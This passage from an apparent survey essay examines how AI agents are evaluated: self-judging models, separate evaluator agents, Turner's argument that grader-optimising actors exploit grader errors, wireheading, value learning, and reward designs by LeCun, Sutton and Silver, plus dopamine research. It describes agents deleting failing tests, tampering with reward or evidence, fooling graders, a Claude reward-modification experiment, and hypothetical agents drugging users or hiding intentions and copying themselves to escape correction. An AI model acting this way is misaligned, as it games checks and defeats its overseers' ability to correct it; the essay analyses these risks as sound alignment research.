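Where the judge's correction comes from seems to matter more than whether the judge shares weights with the policy. URPO's judging was poor without outside rankings, while LaSeR's came close to a separate model's after training with an answer checker. Self-Guide, which has the weakest correction, is the one whose developers had to remove the self-reward before training ended. The tasks and models differ too much for this to be a controlled comparison, but the pattern fits the collapses seen under pure self-reward.

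Experts or answer checkers can correct such a model's verdicts during training. Once developers release it, the model judges a new proof or repair with the same weights that produced it, without them there to catch a mistake shared by the work and the verdict.

### Separating the roles without training

Developers can also separate the roles of author and judge at run time by giving the same model different instructions in different contexts. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system for building web applications with three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. In earlier work, agents had confidently praised their own results even when they were plainly mediocre.

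A separate evaluator was also lenient at first. It sometimes found a real problem, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway, and it tested applications superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times until its grading seemed reasonable. Making a standalone evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

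In this arrangement, the generator and evaluator share weights and there is no training signal. A person's judgement, written into the instructions, replaces the expert scores used in DeepSeekMath-V2. The two agents are separated mainly by the information they have. The evaluator works in its own context and operates the running application through a browser, so it can find a button that does nothing even if the code looks right. Control is less separate, because before each stage the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the two agents negotiate until they agree. But the generator can't ignore a bad verdict. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator receives a list of faults to fix.

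In one comparison, a single agent and the three-agent system each built a program for making video games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the controls, while those from the three-agent system were playable. But the larger system cost over 20 times as much and also had a planner, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the evaluator contributed. When the engineer moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for some tasks that the generator could now do reliably. On harder tasks, it still found missing features, such as a music program's record button that didn't record anything.

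Faults like these are easy to act on, but in research a reviewer's objection may require a new experiment or a new idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewer agent that received only the paper and a conference review form. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the final results.

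The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that one agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and that the other had drawn a general conclusion from six failed methods. It was still somewhat generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, although both had more than half of their model-use budget left. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The reviews contributed to this by listing fatal problems alongside minor ones. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. So although the reviewer had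 separate information, the agents decided what to do with its verdicts.

Taking some of that control away didn't solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever the agent stopped before using up its budget, a loop sent it back to work with a new review. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the earlier agents had largely failed to do, but like them it ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution.

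Kirgis and colleagues see evidence here of a generation-verification gap in research, and suggest that a reliable reviewer could supply the reward for training better agents. DeepSeekMath-V2 did roughly this for proofs, using its verifier's objections to help train the generator and guide its revisions. But mathematicians had first shown that verifier which proofs were good. Here, both research papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

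## Agents that plan to get a high grade

The research agents in those trials received a reviewer's verdict and decided for themselves how to respond. An agent could instead look for whatever paper the reviewer would rate most highly. The reviewer would then be a grader, meaning an evaluator that scores an agent's plans while the agent tries to maximise the score.

A policy shaped by a reward during training may not aim at that reward once training is finished, or even represent it.

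### Reward as a training signal and as a goal

Suppose two repair agents learned from the same tests. One aims to make programs work and the other to make tests pass. As long as the tests are good, both submit the same repairs and earn the same rewards. If the tests contain no lists of even length, the first agent still fixes the median program, while the second has no reason to.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training with policy gradients usually won't produce agents that care mainly about reward. He described a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations about rubbish that led up to it, such as "if there is rubbish in view, grasp it". Once the robot understands the button, it can predict that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then stop collecting rubbish.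 The robot leaves the button alone because that result would go against its current aims.

One objection is that developers keep the agents that earn the most reward, so they should end up with agents that want reward. Turner replied that this selection also favours everything that accompanies reward in training. If the agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as strongly as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care about many other things.

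The writer Gwern disagreed, and the online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. Gwern's counterexample is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained to pull the left lever keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the other lever, because it learned an action rather than a goal. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can also receive the history of its rewards. After training on many such switches, it may, for example, pull the wrong lever five times and then change to the other without changing its weights. The same kind of training algorithm has then produced a policy that tracks and pursues reward.

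By 2025, Turner had given up part of his argument, the assumption that an agent acquires other aims before it learns what reward is. A language model learns about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't turn a model into an agent that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task. He cited an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude by stages to modify its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. That is some evidence against a spontaneous interest in reward, but we can't infer much about more capable models from one model's behaviour in one contrived setting.

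Turner also distinguished seeking reward from finding unintended solutions, such as storing the expected answers to tests. Language models often find such solutions, but we can't tell from this behaviour alone whether they are seeking reward. A model might store answers because it wants a high reward, or because training strengthened a habit of making tests pass.

### The argument against graders

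Later in 2022, Turner considered designs in which the agent does aim at an evaluator's score. His example is an AI system that is supposed to produce diamonds, and his argument has four premises:

1. An actor proposes plans, and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce.
2. The actor's only ultimate aim is to find the plan with the highest score. Training has succeeded in giving it this aim.
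3. The grader scores some plans far too highly.
4. A sufficiently capable actor can find such plans, and some of them score higher than any honest plan.

The actor therefore chooses a plan that fools the grader. Turner also concludes that the actor values evaluations of diamonds and that it values diamonds only as a means of getting those evaluations, so it will abandon diamonds when it finds an easier way to a high score.

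Most of the dispute concerns the third and fourth premises. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat more intelligent. He expected the problem to arise even for simple goals, since a grader for planting flowers must still score every plan the actor might propose. He accepted an exception for a grader that gives 1 to a single plan specified in advance and 0 to everything else. Such a grader has no mistakes to exploit, but it can't help designers who want plans they couldn't have written themselves.

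This problem differs from wireheading, which the repair agent's designers could prevent by locking its test file. A grader can be hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. The actor then has no file to edit, but its plan might still contain an argument that would mislead Einstein. Controlling the grader separately therefore doesn't help, because the actor exploits the scoring rule exactly as its designers wrote it.

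The argument also limits Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than doing. A person can check an honest repair more easily than write one. But if the repairer knows how the checker works and cares only about getting approval, checking the repair may be harder than writing one from scratch.

### Two children

Turner illustrated the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She can get him to care either about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, or about working hard and behaving well.

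At first the two versions of the child act alike. Then the first version comes to understand his mother's judgements better. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher, so the child spends a little less time on his work and a little more near the gym. As he becomes far more intelligent, he works out her evaluation procedure in detail. He might discover that writing a strange sequence of symbols on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He would then write the symbols, because the rating is all he wants.

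The second child has no interest in the blackboard. Turner imagined him arriving at school and meeting friends who are talking about a video game. The child predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in mathematics, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He evaluates this plan in order to work hard, so he isn't drawn to a plan that would only make him think he had worked hard.

The second child can still make mistakes. One commenter imagined him reading a popular book on neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that this could happen, but claimed that the second child makes such errors by accident and wants to avoid them, whereas the first child searches for errors because they serve his goal.

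### How selection favours errors

A planner can choose an overrated plan without trying to fool the grader. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true value of 0, and the grader's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 3.2 on average, all of it error. With ten plans it would be about 1.5, and with a million about 4.9. The grader is unbiased on any one plan, but its score for the winner is too high because the planner picks the plan with the highest score. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

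The result is better if the plans' true values also vary, normally with a standard deviation of 1 and independently of the errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 is about 4.6. As with Gao and colleagues' noisy proxy scores, true value makes up half of the winning score on average, so the winning plan has a true value of about 2.3. Searching a million plans would raise this to about 3.4.

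A planner can correct for this if it knows how reliable its scores are. It multiplies each score by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose V is 1. A routine plan scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange plan scores 4 with an error variance of 9. The corrected estimates are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the planner picks the routine plan. But if it wrongly believed that the strange plan's score was equally reliable, it would estimate that plan's value at 3.2 and choose it. Turner objects to relying on this correction, arguing that a wide search will find the plans whose scoring errors the planner misjudges most.

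Normal errors are rarely very large, but heavy-tailed errors occasionally are. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1, while true values are normal as before. On average, one plan in 1,000 will have an error above 32, and one in a million will have an error above 1,000. True values vary too little to make up such a difference, so the winner is almost always the plan with the largest error. Its average true value is about 0.1 for 1,000 plans and 0.003 for a million, which is worse than choosing from ten plans. Over-optimisation of learned reward models can follow a similar curve, although other causes can produce that shape.

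The outcome depends on whether the plans' true values or the grader's errors have the heavier tail. If the true values had the heavy tail and the errors were normally distributed, most of a very high score would reflect real value, and a wide search would be well worth making. The values of research projects may be distributed this way, with a few projects thousands of times as valuable as a typical one. So the statistics are a reason against searching hard only when the grader's errors can be larger than the differences in value between good plans.

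In all these examples, the planner draws plans at random. An actor that understands its grader can work out where the grader makes mistakes, so it doesn't have to sample a million plans to find a rare one. The first child found the blackboard this way.

Designers could also weaken the search by using a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of taking the top one. If one plan in 1,000 is a fraud with the highest score, a maximiser always chooses it, while a quantiliser that draws from the top 1% chooses it only one time in ten. Turner doubted that designers could find a suitable starting distribution of plans and cut-off. If almost no plans in the starting distribution produce diamonds, the top 1% may also contain few good ones. Similarly, if the agent accepts any plan above a threshold, many of the plans that pass may be bad.

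### Is the alternative any safer?

Turner recommended that designers stop motivating agents by a grader's score, however clever the grader, and instead build agents like the second child. In a related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, he called robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted the warning but not the recommendation. He argued that any capable agent strongly selects its plans for some target, and that outcomes are bad if the target is slightly wrong. An agent that aims at evaluations may trick the evaluator, while an agent with its own values may have acquired the wrong ones. The mother might accidentally raise a son who values difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. In the diamond case, a trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds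 for real ones and reward it. The agent could then come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its ability. Shah thought Turner's comparison was unfair because it compared an agent with a flawed grader to an agent with correctly instilled values.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of them as influences on decisions that apply in particular situations, rather than as a quantity that the agent maximises over every possible plan. His example is a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and starts out elsewhere, he can stay away from the house. An equally serious flaw in a grader is more dangerous, because the actor will search for it and steer towards it. Shah replied that this shows only that some imperfections are harmless. A value for pictures of diamonds would apply in every situation,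 and the agent would not want to correct it.

In a long exchange with Shah, another commenter defended Turner's side by arguing that an agent that values diamonds only needs to acquire that value, while an agent that aims at a grade needs to acquire that aim and also needs a grader it can't exploit. Shah thought that instilling the right value also required a good grader, because trainers who can't judge the agent's plans accurately will reward the wrong ones. He admitted that the argument was loose. For example, judgements that are right 80% of the time might be enough to instil a value, while a grader under constant attack might need to be right more than 99% of the time.

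The crux seems to be that a trainer's judgements only have to be good enough for the plans that come up in training, while a grader in use has to withstand every plan the finished agent can devise. The plans in training come from a less capable agent and may not be designed to deceive. But a trained value also has to guide the finished agent in situations its trainers never saw, and nobody in the exchange could show that this is easier to achieve than building such a grader.

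Several replies pointed out that a grader can be much better than a fixed formula applied only to the finished plan. It could examine the reasoning behind the plan or the agent's whole training history, and it could reject plans that make the actor more intelligent without improving the grader to match. It could also allow for uncertainty about goals. If designers don't know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, the grader can give the highest score to a plan that helps them decide, whereas the designers of an agent with fixed values must decide before training ends. This was Shah's main reason for leaning slightly towards graders.

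Wei Dai, a computer scientist, made a similar point about one of Turner's examples, in which enhanced humans have 5,000 years to evaluate a plan. Turner had suggested that some long sequence of actions would impair their minds as they studied it and make them return an enormous number. Dai said he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI assistants. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate the plan safely, he would return an error code without looking at it. Turner replied that this works only if the whole procedure, including the decision not to look, is robust to every possible plan.

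Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thought that Turner's real target was simple graders that never change. He also argued that the second child seems harmonious only because the example omits the designer. Suppose a designer wants diamonds. An agent may value diamonds according to its own concept of them, or pursue diamonds according to a grader's concept of them. Either concept may differ from the designer's, and a plan that the agent considers ingenious may look to her like exploiting an error. The designer and the agent are in the same conflict in both cases, but it is visible inside the system only when there is a grader.

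People also evaluate plans, but Turner denied that this makes everyone a grader-optimiser. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation to choose. He would be a grader-optimiser only if his sole aim in life were to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. Byrnes made a similar distinction between doing what one feels motivated to do, as nearly everyone does, and planning to have the feeling of motivation, as only a certain kind of hedonist does. Turner did not disagree with this.

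Dai was less reassured by the human example, because people who consider only a few plans at a time still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society would have to think as much as a society does, and might encounter dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner conceded that such ideas might be more common than he had assumed, but noted that other people deliberately design many of them to win converts. Dai also worried that agents that search less thoroughly would lose to competitors that consider every plan. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan must spend effort defending its judgement against the worst ones.

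By the end of 2022, the disagreement had narrowed. Turner clarified that he objected to agents whose main or only aim is to optimise the grader's output, not to every agent that contains a grader. He and Byrnes blamed much of their disagreement on unclear writing. Shah and the other commenter agreed that neither design was obviously better, though each kept his preference. Turner still thought graders were a mistake, but he had no way to get the benefits of a wide search without its risks, and he granted that his preferred kind of agent would be deadly if it had bad values.

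### Judging the future by present standards

An older proposal addresses agents that maximise reward by design. The usual example is AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes one that can take over its own reward signal. Doing so is rational almost by definition for an agent whose only goal is to maximise reward.

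Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the same difficulty. It argues that reinforcement learning can define only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. That is true of an ideal agent like AIXI, though Turner's robot suggests it may not be true of a trained network. Dewey proposes giving the agent a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible future, and having the agent use it to judge the futures it predicts.

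Let h be a possible history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(h|a) its probability if the agent takes action a. A reward maximiser and a utility maximiser choose the actions with the highest values of

Σₕ P(h|a) R(h) and Σₕ P(h|a) U(h),

where R(h) is the total reward that the agent receives in that history and U(h) is the value that its present utility function gives to it. Suppose the repair agent can make an honest repair, which works 70% of the time, or delete the failing test, which is certain to bring a reward of 1. The reward maximiser deletes the test, as before. If U is 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one, deletion is worth 0 and the repair 0.7, so the utility maximiser repairs the program. The agent would also refuse to replace U with a rule that gives every future a value of 1. It judges that change by its present rule, under which the program would still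 be broken.

Designers may not know the right utility function, so Dewey's agent can hold several candidates, with a probability for each, and learn which is correct. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent weights each possible future by how likely it is to bring that future about, and values the future by the candidates that would be probable if it happened. In the post's example, a drone has to bring someone a sandwich at work or at home.

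This learning can bring the problem back in another form. Suppose the customer is equally likely to want the sandwich at work or at home, and the drone succeeds 90% of the time at work and 50% at home. If it asks first, its expected success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Suppose also that it learns the customer's wishes from a calendar that it can edit. If it entered "at work", the easier delivery would appear to be the right one, and its expected success would rise to 0.9. A better learning rule would not count the drone's own entry as evidence. Going straight to work would then have an expected success of only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the drone would do better to ask. The agent must therefore be unable to choose its evidence, much as a reward maximiser must be unable to choose its reward.

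*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) combines the two approaches. Its agent receives rewards but treats them as evidence about the utility function it should maximise. The paper removes the incentive to wirehead by restricting the agent's actions. It defines the restriction in terms of the agent's beliefs, so designers don't have to list every action that counts as wireheading. For example, such a restriction might exclude an action if the agent expects it to produce a reward of 1 whether or not the program works, since that reward would carry no information about the program.

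Reward can thus be evidence as well as a training signal or a goal. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx develops this idea for reinforcement learning more generally. In the standard theory, reward both trains the agent and defines its goal. In the alternative, a hidden quantity determines what is valuable, and rewards are observations of it. Other observations can then change what the agent wants. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without first eating one and being disappointed.

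An agent that judges futures by its present utility function has no incentive to tamper with its reward signal, at least if the function assigns high utility to the right things and the agent can't manipulate what it learns. But this doesn't answer Turner's objection to graders. The child who wants a high rating never interferes with his mother. He imagines possible futures and evaluates them with his present model of her judgement, just as Dewey's agent does with its utility function. If that model gives scribbles on a blackboard a rating of 10 million, he will choose the scribbles. The repair agent has the same weakness if its utility function identifies working programs by a feature that broken ones can also have.

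## Evaluation in designs for general agents and in the brain

The designers of a program-repair agent can write tests that check whether the program works. A general agent will face tasks that nobody listed in advance, so its designers have to decide how much of its evaluator to build in and how much to let the agent learn. A built-in standard may not fit a new task, while a learned one may be wrong from the start or drift later.

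### A fixed cost and a trained critic

One of the most detailed designs comes from Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to minimise a cost, which he compares to discomfort. For a state s of the world, the cost is

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

The first sum is the intrinsic cost, which has hard-wired terms for things such as physical damage, a low battery, curiosity and the company of humans. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The second sum is the critic, whose terms the agent learns. A configurator, the module that prepares the rest of the agent for the current task, sets the weights u and v.

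For routine behaviour, a policy picks an action without computing the cost. For harder problems, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the results with a learned model of the world, adds up the costs of the predicted states, and adjusts the sequence to lower the total. It takes the first action and then plans again. Later it can train the policy to imitate these plans, as AlphaGo Zero's policy learned to imitate its search.

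The critic learns from a memory of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. In the simplest version, its loss is the squared difference between its estimate for a state and the intrinsic cost some time later. This version is an ordinary critic that predicts a cost it can't change. But LeCun also wants the critic to hold learned costs for subgoals, including objectives the agent infers from watching experts. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) adds that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

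These jobs are hard to combine. If the critic only predicts intrinsic cost, the agent will respect a norm only when breaking it leads to something like human displeasure. If breaking the norm is instead a cost in itself, nothing hard-wired corrects the agent when it learns the norm wrongly.

LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting. However, his equation fixes only the individual terms, and the configurator can effectively remove one by giving it a low enough weight. Suppose an honest repair has a 30% chance of leaving the program broken, at a cost of 1. Another plan deletes the user's old files, which lowers that chance to 5% but violates a hard-wired constraint, at a cost of 2. If the constraint has a weight of 1, the expected cost is 0.3 for the honest repair and 2.05 for the other plan, so the agent leaves the files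 alone. If the configurator lowers the weight to 0.1, the expected cost of the second plan falls to 0.25, and the agent deletes the files.

The inputs to the intrinsic cost can also change, because they are descriptions of the world that the agent's perception module has learned to produce. A fixed term for human joy therefore works only if those descriptions keep their meaning as perception improves. The planner also searches for low-cost states, including any to which the cost module wrongly assigns a low cost, so Turner's objection to graders applies even if nobody alters the cost module.

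### The Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes an agent with no hard-wired drives. The environment supplies the reward as a single number at each step, and the agent can learn everything else. The base agent has four parts: perception, which summarises past experience; one or more policies; value functions; and a model that predicts the next state and reward. Each policy has its own value function, which helps train it. To plan, the agent predicts an action's outcome with the model, evaluates that outcome with the value functions, and updates both the policies and the value functions.

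All of this goes on continually, and the designers don't freeze any part of the agent after a training period. This should help with the staleness of frozen evaluators, because the value functions keep learning from the situations the current policy brings about. It doesn't help if the reward is wrong, and the plan doesn't explain how designers should choose the reward. The plan also gives low priority to human-labelled data, because methods that rely on such data don't improve in proportion to computing power.

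In the later steps of the plan, the agent sets its own subtasks. It picks a useful feature of its state description, such as whether the program runs without crashing, and learns a policy for reaching states where that feature is high. The subtask keeps the ordinary reward and adds a bonus only at the end, so a route that loses a lot of reward scores badly. Each subtask has its own value function, and the agent drops subtasks that do not help with planning. Sutton and Barto had warned against rewarding an agent for subgoals. This design avoids the problem they described because the bonuses train separate policies, while the original reward still trains the main one.

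The plan leaves open how the actor, the critic and the features they rely on should interact, which seems right given the conflicting results on shared networks.

### A reward that the user guides

Three years later, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed an agent whose reward function is itself learned. They argue that human ratings limit an agent when experts judge its actions before seeing the consequences, because the agent can't learn a new strategy that the raters don't appreciate, however well it would have worked. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from what actually happens. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe does not.

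To let users choose the goal, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. It is then fine-tuned using the user's satisfaction. For example, if the user walks much more but reports being exhausted, the network could give less weight to steps and more to sleep. They describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below, so that a small amount of feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

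Steven Byrnes had already criticised LeCun's design in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will learn mainly from experience, but he expects their reward scheme to fail. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. If the user's feedback counts towards the reward, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes imagines the reward network choosing weights for 100 measurements. If a capable enough agent would do something terrible to maximise any combination of them, choosing the weights more cleverly would not help.

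Silver gave a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that if the overall goal is human well-being, a system that starts making too many paperclips will detect people's distress and switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers.

The disagreement depends partly on whether feedback arrives in time. Byrnes accepts that developers can keep finding and fixing bad behaviour for a while. He expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. He offers examples, but no proof, to support the claim that every combination is dangerous. But Silver and Sutton don't identify a safe combination, and they present their scheme only as a sketch.

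Byrnes also objects that an agent plans with its learned value function, which the reward corrects only after the agent has acted. His example is the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because their value function rates the plan as bad, even though taking the drug would be very rewarding. Some people go further and change the reward itself. A person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

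This is sensible for the person, but a programmer would be alarmed to find an agent editing its own reward function. The example also qualifies the earlier point that a critic has no standard of its own. Further experience should move a critic's estimates towards the reward, but until then a planning agent acts on its current estimates, and it may act to prevent the experience that would change them.

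### Innate rewards in Byrnes's model

Byrnes's objections draw on his own model of the brain. In this model, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply rewards, such as those for eating when hungry, and the brain learns a value function from these rewards. The value function scores each thought by roughly adding up the scores of its parts. Suppose someone thinks of getting up to fetch some sweets. If eating sweets scores +3 and standing up scores −2, the total is +1 and the person gets up. If tiredness lowers the score for standing up to −4, the total is −1 and the person thinks of something else. The brainstem usually uses this total, but overrides it when it has more direct information, such as the pain of a stubbed toe.

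The innate rewards include social ones, such as a drive to be liked. Byrnes thinks the human reward system depends partly on a person's thoughts, as well as on their actions and the results. The innate circuits would then need some access to the learned parts of the brain. Byrnes says nobody knows how this works, and he studies it hoping to find a reward function that would make an AI system care about people.

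The four proposals draw the line between fixed and learned parts in different places:

| Proposal | Fixed | Learned | Who can change the basic standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | The terms of the intrinsic cost | Critic, policy, perception and world model | Nobody, except through the weights |
| Sutton and colleagues | The reward signal, which the agent takes as given | All four parts of the agent | Left open |
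| Silver and Sutton | Nothing specific | The reward network and the agent | The user, through feedback |
| Byrnes's model of the brain | Innate reward circuits | Value function and world model | The person, to some extent, with drugs |

### Preferences as prior beliefs

Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward signal. *Active inference and agency* (2012), by Friston, Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague, shows how to treat the choice of actions as inference. The agent has a probabilistic model of the world, which includes prior beliefs about the states it will end up in. When its observations don't fit the model, it can revise its beliefs or act to change what it observes. Suppose a person's brain has a very firm prior belief that the body's temperature is 37°C. If the body cools, the person shivers or puts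 on a coat, which makes the belief true again.

To choose between plans, the agent compares the outcomes it predicts with the outcomes its prior describes. In a version that Friston and colleagues published in 2013, it favours the plan with the smallest KL divergence between the two. Suppose the repair agent's prior gives a 98% probability to ending up with a working program. If it picks the faulty function, it will succeed 70% of the time, and the divergence is

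0.7 log(0.7/0.98) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.02) = 0.58.

If it picks the wrong place and succeeds only 10% of the time, the divergence is 3.20. It therefore picks the faulty function, as a reward maximiser would.

This is no coincidence. If Q is the distribution of predicted outcomes and P is the prior, then

KL(Q ‖ P) = −E[log P(o)] − H(Q),

where the average is over outcomes o drawn from Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how varied the outcomes are. Minimising the divergence is the same as maximising an expected reward of log P(o) plus a bonus for variety. With these numbers, a working program earns log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, more than a broken one. Friston, Samothrakis and Montague themselves describe reward and cost functions as absorbed into prior beliefs.

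The bonus can change the agent's choices when its preferences are mild. Suppose the prior gives a working program a probability of 75%. A plan that always works then has a divergence of 0.29, while one that works 75% of the time has a divergence of 0, so the agent chooses the less reliable plan. A reward maximiser would choose the plan that always works, and so would the active inference agent if the prior were 98%.

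Critics of the theory have asked why an agent that tries to avoid surprising observations doesn't stay in a dark, silent room. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in 2012 that people don't expect to live in dark rooms and would be surprised to find themselves in one. The answer is consistent, but it works only because the prior already includes the kind of life people seek.

The agent also must not revise this prior in light of evidence as it would an ordinary belief. If the repair agent keeps succeeding only 40% of the time, its belief about its success rate should fall from 98% towards 40%. If its preference fell too, the agent would end up aiming for a success rate near 40%. Modellers therefore usually specify preferences separately from the beliefs that the agent learns about how the world works. Active inference can do without a learned critic, since the agent scores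 plans with its model, but it still has an evaluator. The prior serves as the reward, and something other than ordinary learning has to set it.

### Looking for the actor and critic in the brain

The best-known link between reinforcement learning and the brain is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons use to signal to others. In recordings from monkeys, these neurons fired when the animals unexpectedly received juice. After a cue had reliably preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and their activity dropped if the juice didn't come. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this activity encodes the temporal-difference error, the quantity used to train a critic and its policy.

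If so, the brain might also have separate regions for the two roles. O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, looked for them in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine. They scanned people during two tasks with juice as the reward. In one, people chose between two pictures, one of which was more likely to bring juice. In the other, a computer chose, and people only pressed a button to show which picture it had chosen. A critic should learn to predict juice in both tasks, but an actor should learn only when the person is choosing.

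The results fitted this prediction. Activity in the ventral (lower) striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks. Activity in part of the dorsal (upper) striatum followed it much more strongly when people made their own choices. This is reasonable evidence that the two regions do different things, but it doesn't establish that one holds values and the other a policy. The dorsal striatum might instead learn a value for each action, as in Q-learning. In addition, these brain scans measure blood oxygen, which is only an indirect sign of what neurons are computing.

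Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, question whether the brain normally makes choices using economic values, which place juice, money and everything else on a single scale. Many neurons become more active as an option's value rises, but Hayden and Niv argue that this activity could reflect other things that change with value, such as attention. Consistent choices don't show that the brain computes values either, because a person can choose as if maximising a quantity without computing it. They propose that the brain may instead learn policies directly.

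A repair agent trained without a critic shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers measure the agent's log-odds of picking one edit over another after a short period of training. The log-odds will tend to be higher where the first edit has been much more successful, so they will correlate with the difference in value between the two edits. But the log-odds are part of the agent's policy, and the agent has no component that predicts success.

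Hayden and Niv's argument is about how the brain compares options when choosing. It counts less against a critic used only for learning, since an actor-critic agent can also choose actions without consulting values.

Dopamine doesn't always carry information about value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose one of two responses depending on a sound. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the part nearest the back of the head, and found that it signalled how unexpected the mouse's action was given the sound. For example, if a mouse goes left 60% of the time after a certain sound, this action prediction error would be 0.4 when it goes left. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error would be only 0.05. The error doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

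Greenstreet and colleagues manipulated this signal and showed that it affects learning. It strengthens whatever association the mouse repeats, whether or not the action was right. Their model and experiments indicate that it can't teach a mouse which response earns a reward. The mouse has to learn that first from the reward prediction error, which other dopamine signals carry, and the action signal then turns the behaviour into a stable habit.

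This resembles training by majority vote, except that the mice also learn from a signal based on reward. These results support some division of labour in the brain, though not simply between one actor and one critic, since part of what trains the policy isn't an evaluation.

### The puzzle of reward

Even a complete map of these circuits might not show what corresponds to the reward function in people. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that whatever plays this role must meet two demands that are in tension. It must be simple enough for innate signals to supply, because it updates the brain's estimates of value, and it must also be what a person is fundamentally trying to achieve.

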